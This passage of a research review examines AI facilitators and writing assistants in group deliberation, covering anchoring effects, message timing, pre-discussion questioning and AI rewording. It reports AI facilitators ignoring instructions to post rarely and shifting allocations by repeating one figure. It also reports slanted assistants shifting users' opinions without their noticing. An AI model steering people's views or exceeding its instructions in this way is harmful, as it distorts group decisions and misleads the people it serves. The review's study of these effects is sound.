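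A repeated number can act as an anchor, pulling people's estimates towards it. Suppose three members want to give a charity 40%, 35% and 10%, an average of 28.3%. The facilitator writes, "One suggestion is 10%. How does everyone feel about that?" If the other two each move a fifth of the way towards 10%, they go to 34% and 30%, and the average falls to 24.7%. If the facilitator mentions the figure again and they move a fifth of the remaining distance, they reach 29.2% and 26%, and the average falls to 21.7%.

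The charity has now lost 6.6 points, although nobody has argued against it and the facilitator has done nothing but quote one member accurately. The members even agree more closely, since the gap between the highest and lowest figures has shrunk from 30 points to 19. If the facilitator had listed all three figures and everyone had moved towards their average, the average would have stayed at 28.3%. This suggests that a facilitator should quote either every proposal or none.

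Something similar happened in one of the published chats. Bear (participants had animal nicknames) wanted 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for orphans. Alligator had given the animal charities 50% each but offered to change. Badger leaned towards animals without giving figures. Gemini described both splits and pointed out that Alligator's might leave the orphans with nothing. Bear replied that 50-50 would be fine too. Gemini then proposed 50-50, invited anyone to argue for a small "symbolic percentage" for orphans, and asked each member in turn to agree. They all did, so the group adopted the most extreme proposal even though Alligator had been willing to drop it.

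GPT-5 mini went further in another chat by opening with three ready-made splits, which is a content intervention. It also kept recalculating the group's average and eventually got it wrong. Swan wanted 40% for children, 40% for Sudan and 20% for the rainforest, but typed "40-40-20", which in the order GPT-5 mini had prescribed meant 40% for the rainforest. Swan then added "20 for rainforest", but GPT-5 mini still used 40%. Its final proposal gave the rainforest charity 21% instead of the correct average of 14%, and the difference came out of aid to Sudan. Time ran out four seconds later, before anyone could correct it.

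The shift away from the women's charity is unlikely to be chance. Nine charities and two facilitators make 18 comparisons, and a standard correction for that many tests requires a *p*-value below about 0.003, while this one was below 0.001. Still, only about 75 groups per condition discussed any given charity, and the researchers hadn't planned to compare individual charities. They call that analysis exploratory, along with their analysis of who spoke how much, because they had chosen the sample size to detect changes in consensus. They also report that Gemini increased donations to an animal charity in the first study, but that evidence is weaker because the first study had no unfacilitated groups, so they had to use those from the second study for comparison.

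Their explanation is less certain than the shift. If restating proposals were the only cause, we would expect the summarising facilitator to have the larger effect, but the facilitator that mostly asked questions had the larger effect. The researchers also note that allocations shifted more for charities that people disagreed about more. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would chance, because averages vary more when opinions vary more.

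The members' own reasons, rather than steering, may also explain the shift. In one unfacilitated chat, a member complained that the women's charity was "too vague" and asked what it would spend the money on. A facilitator's questions might bring out such doubts, and the other members might find them convincing. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign some groups a facilitator that is allowed to quote figures and others one that isn't.

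If every group had carried equal weight, the two facilitators together would have cost the women's charity only about $65 of the $6,281 that the second study gave away. On a city budget of $10 million, though, a shift of 5.5 percentage points would move $550,000, and a city that monitored only how well its residents agreed would not notice.

### Feeling included

Participants in the second study said afterwards that they preferred the facilitated rounds, especially participants who had said that the allocations mattered to them. When explaining their choice, 90 of those who preferred the summarising facilitator and 106 of those who preferred the principles-based one mentioned inclusivity, while nobody who preferred the unfacilitated round did. One participant wrote that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard".

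The transcripts don't support this. The researchers measured inequality as the variance in the number of messages each of the three members sent. It was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with the summarising one and 2.1 with the principles-based one, which are too close to count as a difference. The principles-based facilitator did choose to invite quiet members 252 times in 225 discussions, though it can't have posted a message for every remedy it chose. Parisi and colleagues call the result an "illusion of inclusion".

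The illusion may be narrower than that phrase suggests. After every round, participants rated how far they had felt "heard and understood", and the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either one. So participants reported greater inclusion when they explained their preference for a facilitator, but not when they rated a discussion they had just finished. Perhaps those who liked the facilitator cited inclusion because it sounded like a respectable reason. Or perhaps inclusion did improve in a way that message counts miss, because a member whose point the facilitator acknowledges may have more influence on the group without typing more. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often the others took up a quiet member's ideas.

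Participants' reports about thinking have the same weakness. Those who preferred the principles-based facilitator most often cited its questions (134 mentions), which one person said "prompted us to think deeper". But the count of reasoning words shows no sign of deeper thinking. This matters beyond the experiment because developers use people's preferences to train models.

### How much the facilitators said

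In most facilitated discussions, the facilitator wrote more than all three members put together. These are averages per five-minute discussion:

| Facilitator | Members' messages | Members' words | Facilitator's messages | Facilitator's words | Facilitator's share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 134 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Summarising (Gemini) | 14.0 | 128 | 4.3 | 186 | 59% |
| Principles-based (Gemini) | 14.0 | 132 | 3.9 | 120 | 48% |
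| Brief instruction, Haiku | 12.4 | 122 | 2.0 | 226 | 65% |
| Brief instruction, Gemini | 10.3 | 116 | 6.1 | 539 | 82% |
| Brief instruction, GPT-5 mini | 10.9 | 100 | 5.1 | 579 | 85% |

In the second study, groups with a facilitator wrote only about one fewer message in every fifteen. The last three rows come from different participants, so we can't simply subtract them from the first row. Within the first study, though, members wrote least in the rounds with the two wordiest models.

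Instructing the models to keep messages short seems to have worked. When asked for one to three sentences, Gemini averaged 43 words per message as a summariser and 31 as a principles-based facilitator, compared with 88 under the brief instruction. Instructing them to post less often worked less reliably. Under the settings in both studies, the models were supposed to speak rarely and wait for at least three to five participant messages between posts. With the brief instruction, Gemini posted once for every 1.7 participant messages and GPT-5 mini once for every 2.1. Only Haiku waited long enough on average, posting once for every 6.2. Designers who want a quiet facilitator may need to enforce the frequency limit in software.

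Participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to the more restrained Haiku, even though Haiku's groups moved towards agreement at least as much as the others. They also rated Haiku much lower for making the discussion productive (3.1 out of 5, against 4.1 and 4.2). People may judge a facilitator partly by how active it seems.

Nevertheless, interruption was the most common complaint about the summarising facilitator, with 71 comments. One participant objected that "it just wanted me to repeat and clarify what I already said". Another 39 comments asked it to do more, such as propose concrete options. For the principles-based facilitator, 52 comments asked for more or better-aimed questions, while 46 complained about interruptions or length. No fixed number of messages would satisfy both groups, so the timing of a facilitator's messages matters more than their number.

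### When to speak

Córdova and colleagues cite a brainstorming experiment by Rayan and colleagues (2025) in which an AI system's cues widened the range of topics, but participants found badly timed cues disruptive. Córdova's own facilitator had to pass a threshold before it spoke.

One approach is to have the system speak when it has something worth saying. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025), by Liu, Fang and colleagues, describes an agent that keeps generating possible remarks in the background while people talk. It scores how strongly it is motivated to express each one and speaks when the score is high enough. People judged its turn-taking more appropriate than that of earlier systems, which mainly tried to predict who would speak next. *DiscussLLM* (2025), by Patel, Melvin and colleagues, proposes training a model directly on the right moments to speak, without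 modelling motivation.

A weakness of this approach is that a remark can be worth making long before people are ready for it. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, models placed ready-made messages in real chats. They spoke on average 27% of the way through a conversation, while participants would have placed the same messages about halfway through. Only 1% of the models' placements came too late for everyone. In the reasoning models produced before speaking, 93% of the justifications were that the message was relevant to the discussion, and only 0.14% weighed whether to wait.

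A typical participant would have accepted a message anywhere within a range of six turns, so a facilitator has some leeway in its timing. Models differed widely, and the best one picked a participant's ideal turn 33% of the time, more often than the human outsiders did. The benchmark cannot show whether a well-timed message improves the discussion, because participants chose the moments afterwards and nobody received the messages live.

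Another approach is to speak only when something has gone wrong. In *ProACT*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) list eight breakdowns, including a forgotten constraint, a discussion that goes round in circles and a commitment made before anyone has checked the risks. Their system stays silent if it finds none of these, or if people are already fixing the problem. They tested it on 3,244 moments, most of them from real meetings and software discussions. According to the reference labels, an assistant should speak in half of these moments and stay silent in the other half.

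The system was designed for restraint, but with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 it still spoke at 39.3% of the moments that called for silence. It also stayed silent at roughly 28% (calculated from the published error rates) of the moments when it should have spoken. The same model without the system spoke at every moment that called for silence, but that is a weak comparison because the researchers had it reply every time.

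Yang and colleagues report better results, but it was another language model that judged 90% of the system's choices at the quiet moments appropriate. For the figures to be consistent, this judge must have approved of at least 70% of the interruptions. It may have been right and the labels too strict, since language models had also produced most of the labels. But no participant in the conversations said whether they would have welcomed the message. The quality of the system's messages improved most late in long discussions, when people could have forgotten more.

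*Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent with a narrower rule. The agent follows a document that the group is discussing and speaks only if people miss or misstate a fact and don't correct themselves after a pause. It also shows its source on a screen. The pause is a sensible addition to any rule of this kind, because the agent doesn't need to speak if a colleague makes the correction first.

Silence can also be a mistake, and the scoring rules in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* count it as one when a discussion has barely started, because there isn't yet a discussion to protect. The facilitator should then ask for reasons or raise other options. If the discussion stalls, it should ask one named person one question. Once the group has settled the matter, the facilitator should briefly confirm this and let people move on. The rules also count approving a quick, early agreement as an error, because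 agreement without reasons "is not a decision when most of the time remains". The principles-based facilitator in the charity experiment was meant to do something similar, but it usually checked that people agreed without testing the agreement.

### Whom to address

How much a facilitator can say depends partly on whom it addresses, because a message to the whole group interrupts everyone. Do and colleagues expected that naming a quiet person in public would work better than a public appeal to the whole group, because of social pressure. They expected the reverse for private messages, since nobody else would know the person had received one. The slogan experiment contradicted both predictions.

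The recommended way to prompt quiet participants depends on the situation. If everybody is quiet, the agent should write in public. If repeated prompts would make one person feel singled out, it should address the whole group. In a classroom, it could ask another student to invite the quiet student to contribute. The experiment was small, so these are suggestions to test.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

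Companies have had to settle these questions for products that people already use. In November 2025, OpenAI launched a pilot of group chats in ChatGPT, which let up to 20 people share a conversation with the model (Axios, *ChatGPT slides into our group chats*, 2025). OpenAI wrote that it had taught ChatGPT "new social behaviors", including when to respond and when to stay quiet. From July 9, 2026, users could no longer create or join group chats, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. OpenAI said it made this change to simplify the product, so the closure is little evidence of whether the timing rules worked.

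Anthropic has published more detailed rules for Claude Tag, which puts its model Claude into channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. By default, Claude reads the messages in a channel and considers whether to respond, even if nobody has addressed it. According to Anthropic's documentation, it usually does nothing. Claude may reply if it already has the answer and the answer fits in one message. It may also offer to take on a task, either in public or on a card that only one person can see. If that person accepts, everyone in the thread sees the suggestion, which avoids some of the secrecy that participants in the hiring experiment disliked. Members can silence Claude in a single thread. They can also make it wait for a mention throughout the channel, unless an administrator has locked that setting.

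Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes a change in how Claude decides when to respond. Previously, a small program decided whether Claude should act by looking at each message on its own. Now Claude also considers the channel's recent history, and Anthropic grades its choices on how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is and whether a person would be better placed to answer. The company reports that Claude became "roughly 30% better" at judging when to respond, but the announcement doesn't describe the test or give a baseline.

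OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own messaging accounts, is stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, it replies in group chats only when someone mentions it, unless the user changes the setting. For chats in which the agent should follow everything, OpenClaw recommends a mode that keeps whatever the model writes private unless it uses a tool to send a message. In the older design, the model always produced an answer and had to write a code word to stay silent. With the newer mode, a model that fails to follow an instruction stays silent instead of interrupting, which might have helped the facilitators that ignored their instruction to speak rarely.

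These rules all aim to make an assistant tolerable at work, but one of them could backfire in a deliberation. Claude records whether people in a channel act on its unprompted replies or ignore them, and it speaks less where they ignore them. That makes sense for offers to fix a bug, but the groups in the city experiment all started with the same wrong favourite. A group like that may well ignore the one message that questions its choice, and an assistant with this rule would then learn to stop objecting where objections are most needed.

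## Does private help with thinking and wording improve the discussion that follows?

To avoid interrupting a discussion, some researchers have a chatbot question people privately beforehand and then leave them to talk among themselves. Others have a language model suggest better wording while someone drafts a message. In one large experiment, seven minutes of questioning made the discussions that followed slightly better. Suggested wording can make the other side feel understood, but it can also make writers look more certain than they are. A biased assistant can also change writers' opinions.

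### Can people deliberate alone?

The political theorist Robert Goodin thinks that much of deliberation takes place inside each person's head, as they take in facts, weigh them and imagine how others see the matter. He calls this "deliberation within". In 2003, he and Simon Niemeyer reported that members of citizens' juries changed their views more while gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussion.

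Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber expect less of solitary thought. According to their theory, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to argue with one another. Someone who thinks alone tends to collect reasons for what they already believe, without the objections they would soon hear in an argument.

People may only need time and a few good questions before they meet, if Goodin is right. But if Mercier and Sperber are right, this private preparation could harden people's opinions unless somebody challenges their reasoning. A chatbot can do that before they have to face anyone who disagrees. In *Bridging the Divide*, Willis (2026) makes a philosophical case for this kind of rehearsal, in which people try out their reasons without the social consequences of a real quarrel.

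### Seven minutes of questions

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of preparation on 1,173 Americans. Each participant read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. For the next seven minutes, about a third talked to a chatbot, a third wrote down their thoughts, and the rest watched an unrelated video. They then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in 391 groups of three, without any AI system. Everyone in a group had done the same activity beforehand.

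The chatbot was Gemma 4, an open model from Google. It was told to help people separate what they knew from what they assumed, for instance by asking how the policy would work in practice. It could ask once for the main reason behind a person's view, but it was not supposed to keep asking for more reasons on the same side. It could also invite people to imagine how an opponent would reason. It was not supposed to praise or criticise anyone's position or try to make it less extreme, and it had to keep each reply to two or three sentences. The written exercise covered the same points with three fixed questions.

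One supporter of the Medicaid rule told the chatbot that people who receive help should contribute to society. The chatbot asked what the process would look like, and the participant admitted having no idea. It then asked how the rule fitted with the fact that people may need to be healthy before they can work. In the group discussion, the same participant said that the rule might unfairly hurt people who were too ill to work. Li and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it isn't typical, but it shows the effect they hoped for.

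These are mostly process interventions, but the instructions also let the chatbot introduce one opposing consideration itself, which is a content intervention. For example, it told an opponent of facial recognition that supporters might think identifying suspects quickly is worth the loss of privacy.

### How to score a message

Li and colleagues measured discussion quality with a version of the Discourse Quality Index that they had adapted for online chat. A scorer first discards messages unrelated to the policy, then rates the rest on seven dimensions.

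Suppose a group is discussing whether a town should close its high street to cars. One member writes, "I'm against closing the street." Another writes, "Tom's point about deliveries is a good one. But I'd still close the street, because fewer children would be hit by cars on the way to school, and the people in the flats, who can't afford to move, would breathe cleaner air. Could we let vans in before eight?" Under the published rules, the two messages would score roughly as follows:

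| Dimension | Range | Short message | Long message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement: does it respond to others? | 0–1 | 0 | 1 (takes up Tom's point) |
| Level of justification: does it link the demand to reasons? | 0–3 | 0 | 3 (two complete reasons) |
| Content of justification: does it appeal to the common good? | 0–2 | 1 (neutral) | 2 (helps people who are badly off) |
| Respect for the groups affected | 0–2 | 1 (nothing positive or negative) | 1 (nothing positive or negative) |
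| Respect for others' demands | 0–2 | 1 (nothing positive or negative) | 1 (nothing positive or negative) |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | 0 (ignores them) | 3 (praises one) |
| Constructive politics: does it look for agreement? | 0–2 | 0 | 2 (proposes a compromise) |
| Total | 0–15 | 3 | 13 |

The group's score is the average over all its relevant messages. A bare statement of opinion earns three points, because saying nothing about other people counts as implicit respect. Oddly, a message that insults a counterargument gets one point for mentioning it, while a message that ignores it gets none. More importantly, the index scores an argument's form regardless of whether its claims are true, so the long message would still score 13 if no car had ever hit a child on that street.

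### Better discussions, mostly where people disagreed

Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.23 points higher than groups that had watched the video (95% interval from 0.06 to 0.39 points, *d* = 0.31). The difference would be about the same if one message in nine had gained two points, perhaps by proposing a compromise, and the rest had stayed the same. The chatbot groups also scored 0.19 points higher than groups that had done the written exercise (*d* = 0.27). The written exercise made almost no difference compared with the video (*d* = 0.05).

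It is less clear what improved. The chatbot did not raise any of the seven dimensions significantly compared with the video, although justification, respect for counterarguments and the search for agreement all rose a little. People gave better justifications after using the chatbot than after the written exercise. The chatbot seems to have helped speakers at every level, while writing mainly helped those who were already scoring well. Unlike a list of questions, a chatbot can help someone who gets stuck after one sentence.

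Some of the benefit may have come from facts that people looked up. The chatbot suggested that participants search for answers to their factual questions, and more of them reported seeking outside information than participants in the other two conditions. An experiment that told participants in every condition to look something up would show how much the chatbot's own questions contributed.

The advantage over the video was larger in the 303 groups whose members started on opposite sides (*d* = 0.38) and nearly disappeared in the 88 groups without opposing members (*d* = 0.04). This makes sense, because practice in thinking about the other side is most useful when someone in the group holds that view. But the evidence for a difference is weak. The gap between the two effects has a standard error of about 0.18 (calculated from the published intervals), so chance could explain it. The topic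 might also be responsible, since about three quarters of the groups without opposing members were discussing public broadcasting.

Talking to the chatbot beforehand didn't stop these like-minded groups from moving further in the direction they already leaned. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (as extreme as possible), their members became 0.24 points more extreme during the discussion if they had talked to the chatbot, 0.35 if they had done the written exercise and 0.36 if they had watched the video, but these differences were not significant. In groups with opposing members, the average hardly moved.

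### A model scored the transcripts

Gemma scored each of the 10,486 messages three times. To check the scores, Li and colleagues had another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score the same messages. The two models' group scores correlated at 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Three people also rated each message in a sample of 108. Among the 89 messages that both Gemma and the human majority judged relevant, Gemma's total scores correlated with the human raters' at 0.70. Agreement was good on the level of justification (0.74) but close to zero on respect for groups (0.05), partly because most messages got the same score on that measure.

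These checks suggest that Gemma's total score measures something that people also recognise. They don't rule out a bias in favour of the groups that had talked to the chatbot, because Gemma was also the chatbot. People may pick up a partner's way of framing an argument within seven minutes, and a model may rate its own framing highly. The human sample is large enough to test the scorer but too small to show whether people would also have rated those groups higher. Having people score a few messages from every group, without knowing how each group had prepared, would settle this.

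### Earlier changes of mind

During the seven minutes, 30.1% of the people who talked to the chatbot changed their rating of the policy on a seven-point scale, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote and 17.4% of those who watched the video. The video was unrelated to the policy and gave viewers no reason to reconsider, so its figure is a useful baseline for how often people answer the same question slightly differently the second time. More people also switched sides, or moved into or out of neutrality, after the chatbot (13.8%) than after writing (7.4%) or the video (6.4%).

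By the end of the discussion, the difference had disappeared. People in all three conditions had moved by about three quarters of a point on average, and in the same direction on each policy. The chatbot seems to have made some of the rethinking happen earlier without adding to it. The similar shifts across conditions are also the best evidence that it didn't steer people, at least on these three policies.

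Most of the chatbot's effects on attitudes also faded. Before the discussion, people who had talked to the chatbot rated their understanding of their opponents' reasons higher than the video group (*d* = 0.16) and the writing group (*d* = 0.17) did. After the discussion, these differences were no longer significant. Li and colleagues suggest that the other groups caught up by talking to real opponents. If so, a survey given only at the end would miss most of the chatbot's benefit, which came during the discussion.

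The written exercise had two effects of its own. It made people less confident that they understood the policy, and this lasted until the end. Psychologists have found that people overrate how well they understand things until they have to explain how those things work. In this study, 41.7% of the writers admitted a gap in their knowledge, compared with 21.5% of those who talked to the chatbot. But people who admitted a gap did not argue better afterwards. Writing also left people slightly more extreme than the video did (*d* = 0.14), as Mercier and Sperber would predict. That difference could be due to chance, since it was one of 18 comparisons made at that stage, and it disappeared after the discussion.

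The experiment found that preparation can improve a discussion, as Goodin argued, but only when something responds to what people say, as Mercier and Sperber's theory would suggest. A stricter test of Goodin's idea would give people longer than seven minutes, as a citizens' jury does.

### Questions that make people more moderate

José Ramón Enríquez reports a different effect in *Beyond argumentation* (2025), a working paper on two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants in total. His chatbot used Socratic dialogue, asking questions to draw out people's arguments for their own position. On gun restrictions related to mental health, this moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing or two other AI tools, one that helped people manage their emotions and one that corrected their grammar.

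The second experiment, on abortion, handguns and voter identification, compared the questions with grammar correction. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also gave more to causes associated with the other party and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Only some of the effects lasted a month.

People became more moderate by listing reasons for what they already thought, which is surprising because Mercier and Sperber warn about that habit. In the transcripts, the quality of people's arguments did not improve, but they considered other perspectives more, which may explain the change. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found better justifications than after the written exercise and no extra change of opinion overall. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Li and colleagues measured what people wrote to one another in a group, while Enríquez measured what individuals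 believed and did after talking to the chatbot.

More moderate views aren't necessarily better, because an extreme position is sometimes right. The effect was also concentrated among people who were unsure of their views, rarely talked to the other party and tended to follow cues from political elites. Perhaps these people had the most to gain from thinking a question through, but they may also be the most likely to give the chatbot the answers they think are expected. Participants felt as much in control as those who used the other tools, but they could have felt that way under either explanation.

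The format of the private conversation seems to matter too. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people argued for or against their own position with a chatbot that either tried to win or looked for common ground. The design of the dialogue affected how they felt about the opposing group afterwards. Participants who talked to a chatbot reported more mental effort than those who did a task without AI (7.0 against 6.4 on a nine-point scale). If an organiser adds such a conversation before a public meeting, the people with the least time may drop out.

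The method is already available outside the laboratory through the Socratic dialogue module on Deliberation.io, the platform Enríquez used. Washington, D.C. became the first American city to use the platform in July 2025, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

### Rewording a message before it is sent

Private help can also continue during the discussion. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment, which paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for text conversations in October 2022. In some pairs, chosen at random, one person had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. At every other turn, the assistant held back that person's message and offered three rewordings. The person could send one, edit one or keep the original.

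Each rewording used a different technique. Suppose someone typed, "Background checks are pointless, criminals just steal guns." The assistant might restate the partner's view first: "You think checks would keep guns away from dangerous people, but I think criminals would just steal them." It might validate the partner, acknowledging that the other view is legitimate without agreeing with it: "I can see you care a lot about safety, but I think checks are pointless because criminals just steal guns." Or it might only make the message more polite: "I'm not sure checks would help much, since criminals can steal guns." People accepted a suggestion about two thirds of the time.

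The person without the assistant benefited most. In conversations with at least one suggestion, these partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they had felt heard and understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, the willingness to respect political opponents and let them make their case. In conversations that ran to full length, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. However, only 44% of participants were in conversations that long, and the comparison assumes that the suggestions didn't affect who stayed.

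People who used the assistant did not think their conversations were any better, but their reciprocity rose nearly as much as their partners' did. Neither person's views on gun policy changed more than they did in conversations without the assistant. The researchers contacted participants again almost three months later and found no lasting effect.

Argyle and colleagues note that their measure of quality differs from the usual ones in research on deliberation, such as the rigour of arguments. A partner may feel understood because GPT-3 wrote an accurate restatement, even if the person who clicked on it understood nothing. Similarly, participants in the charity experiment praised the facilitator for including everyone, although message counts showed no change. The rise in reciprocity among users suggests that sending more respectful messages also had some effect on the sender. Asking users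 afterwards to explain their partner's position would be a simple test of whether they understood it.

The claim that the assistant changed the tone and kept the content also needs qualifying. The researchers showed that the reworded messages covered the same topics as the originals, but they also contained more hedges and expressions of agreement. In the polite version above, "pointless" became "I'm not sure", which is a different opinion about the same topic. Softening objections this way may help two strangers get along, but a group that needs to know how strongly its members object would lose information.

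### Later tests of the idea

Later studies have examined parts of this result without repeating the experiment exactly. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) used a language model to vary political messages and measured the quality of replies from people in the United States and Britain. Justification, a civil tone and willingness to compromise all improved the replies, but the message's partisanship made no difference. Together, the three features made a high-quality reply 1.6 to 2 times as likely. As in the gun experiment, people became more open to other viewpoints but did not change their political attitudes.

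This result supports the idea that wording affects the replies people get. It also indicates that giving reasons helps, as does being polite. Because the model controlled every message, the result shows what good wording can do, but not what happens when people decide whether to use it.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) examines whether criticism can be made kinder without being weakened. The researchers took replies telling someone on an internet forum that they had behaved badly and rewrote them to sound more receptive, that is, to show that the writer had engaged with the other person's side. Each rewrite still said that the person was in the wrong. In a preregistered experiment, 200 people compared the versions and saw value in the receptive ones. An assistant can therefore soften how a criticism is worded without changing its verdict, at least when researchers select rewordings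 that do so.

The results were worse when everybody had help. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five. Some groups had no AI tool. In each of the others, everyone had the same tool, which was either a chatbot to consult, suggested replies, ideas for starting a conversation, or feedback on a draft. The groups spent ten minutes on each of three topics: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income.

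All four tools made comments longer, and the conversation starters also made participation more even. But no tool made people think better of the other members' comments. People in groups with the chatbot or the conversation starters found those comments less informative and lower in quality than people in groups without AI did. With every tool except suggested replies, people also rated the replies they received lower. Participants complained of generic, robotic text. In groups with tools, they suspected around 40% of the other members of using AI, compared with 14% in groups without tools.

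This doesn't refute Argyle and colleagues, whose assistant had a narrower job. It reworded what a person had already written to acknowledge their partner, while some of the tools in the later experiment supplied things to say. But in the gun experiment, only one person in each pair had help. If both had used it, each might have begun to suspect that the other's sympathy was automatic, which could make it worth little. This is untested.

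The suggested replies had another drawback for deliberation. People could choose a reply that agreed with the previous speaker, disagreed or stayed neutral. They chose agreement 49% of the time and disagreement 21%, and they favoured agreement more when discussing basic income than when discussing pets. An assistant that lets people agree with one click could lead a group to settle too early, which is already a common problem.

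Feedback on drafts looks more promising, because the writer still has to do the rewriting. In the political discussion, the most common change after feedback was to the argument, but in the discussion of cats, people often ignored the feedback. Some participants said the feedback made them reflect more deeply, and some found it exhausting.

### More confident than the writer

Rewording can also change how a group sees its members. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. One of three AI models then wrote another paragraph from each person's rating, notes or full text, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing where they came from.

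On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. The writers also seemed better informed, friendlier, richer and more educated. These distortions were smaller, but still present, when the model only rewrote or improved the person's full paragraph. In the gun experiment, the assistant did nearly the opposite and added hedges. GPT-3 was given three specific techniques for acknowledging a partner there, while these models were given a general request to write or improve an opinion. The instructions probably matter more than whether a machine does the rewording.

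The effect on confidence may be the most serious for a group, because it was uneven. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure gained 18.3 points, while those who already sounded confident gained 2.6. Hesitant writers may get a fairer hearing as a result, and readers have less chance to discount someone who seems poorly educated. But groups also use people's doubt to judge how reliable a claim is. If Chloe has only heard a rumour that the harbour hotel's lift is broken, the others need to know that she isn't sure.

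In a game with real money, readers acted on these impressions and entrusted more to writers who had used AI. The AI-assisted paragraphs also changed readers' opinions more than the unassisted ones. This advantage was clear when the AI had greatly distorted how the writer came across, but absent when the distortion was small.

Letting people refuse or edit the text gave them little protection. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. Most said they didn't want to seem more extreme, but warning them that this might happen didn't change how often they edited or which version they chose.

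Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration either, but a more elaborate method did. The researchers trained two models to predict how extreme readers would find each text, had the assistant write several versions, and picked the one closest to the person's own position. This reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. It also lowered the share of writers who preferred the AI version from 59% to 49%, because a less extreme paragraph tended to sound less confident and less clear.

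### Assistants with a slant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant designed to favour one side, unlike the assistants discussed so far. They asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to argue for one answer. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, their opinions had also moved towards the answer it argued for.

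In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found that biased AI autocomplete suggestions shifted people's views on societal issues, and that most participants didn't notice the bias (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2024; published in *Science Advances*, March 2026). The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and warning people before or after they wrote did not help (Digital Watch, *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*). One proposed explanation is that people come to believe what they have written themselves.

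The people in these experiments could reject any suggestion, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why that wasn't enough. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but a slanted assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. For example, someone might be willing to accept three arguments for closing the high street and three against. If the assistant offers only the three in favour, this person can judge each one honestly and still send the group a one-sided message. The researchers say their evidence is not strictly causal, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

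Enríquez and colleagues recommend making AI assistance optional and offering several suggestions, so that people don't anchor on one. In the gun experiment, the assistant offered three at a time. But several suggestions help only if they differ in substance, and three from the same slanted assistant may all leave out the same argument.

A chatbot that asks questions has a weaker form of the same power, because it could probe one side's assumptions harder than the other's. An organisation using one could check for this by comparing the questions the chatbot asked each side.

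## Does it help when an AI system argues for a view nobody has raised?

Private preparation with a chatbot barely helped groups whose members already agreed. An AI system that joins such a group's discussion could itself argue for a view nobody has raised. It could act as a devil's advocate or as a persona, an invented character who speaks for people who aren't present. Both are content interventions. In the small studies so far, participants mostly welcomed the extra views, but there is little evidence that their groups made better decisions.

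### Why disagree on purpose?

When everyone in a group supports a plan, the plan's assumptions tend to go untested. A citizens' panel might agree on a carbon tax because it will push people to use less fuel. That assumes people can use less, which an opponent of the tax would probably question. An opponent also brings arguments that a like-minded group lacks. If such groups become more extreme because members keep hearing new reasons for the same side, a few good reasons for the other side should slow that shift.

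The Catholic Church made devil's advocacy an official practice in 1587, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). A devil's advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood until the Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the method with dialectical inquiry, in which someone also argues for a counterproposal. Among 25 groups with a complex planning task, those with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to produce their plans.

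A dissenter may help even without convincing anyone. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth points out in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority gets its power from being unanimous. Once one person dissents, even with a wrong answer, others feel freer to disagree.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

Nemeth nevertheless advises against appointing a devil's advocate, because assigned dissent worked worse than sincere dissent in two experiments. In the earlier one, which Spirituality & Health describes, groups of four people, separated by partitions, discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Everyone favoured a low sum. The messages they read from one another were scripted. Each participant saw two supposed colleagues who always agreed with them. Depending on the version of the experiment, the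 third also agreed, argued for a high sum as if out of conviction, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

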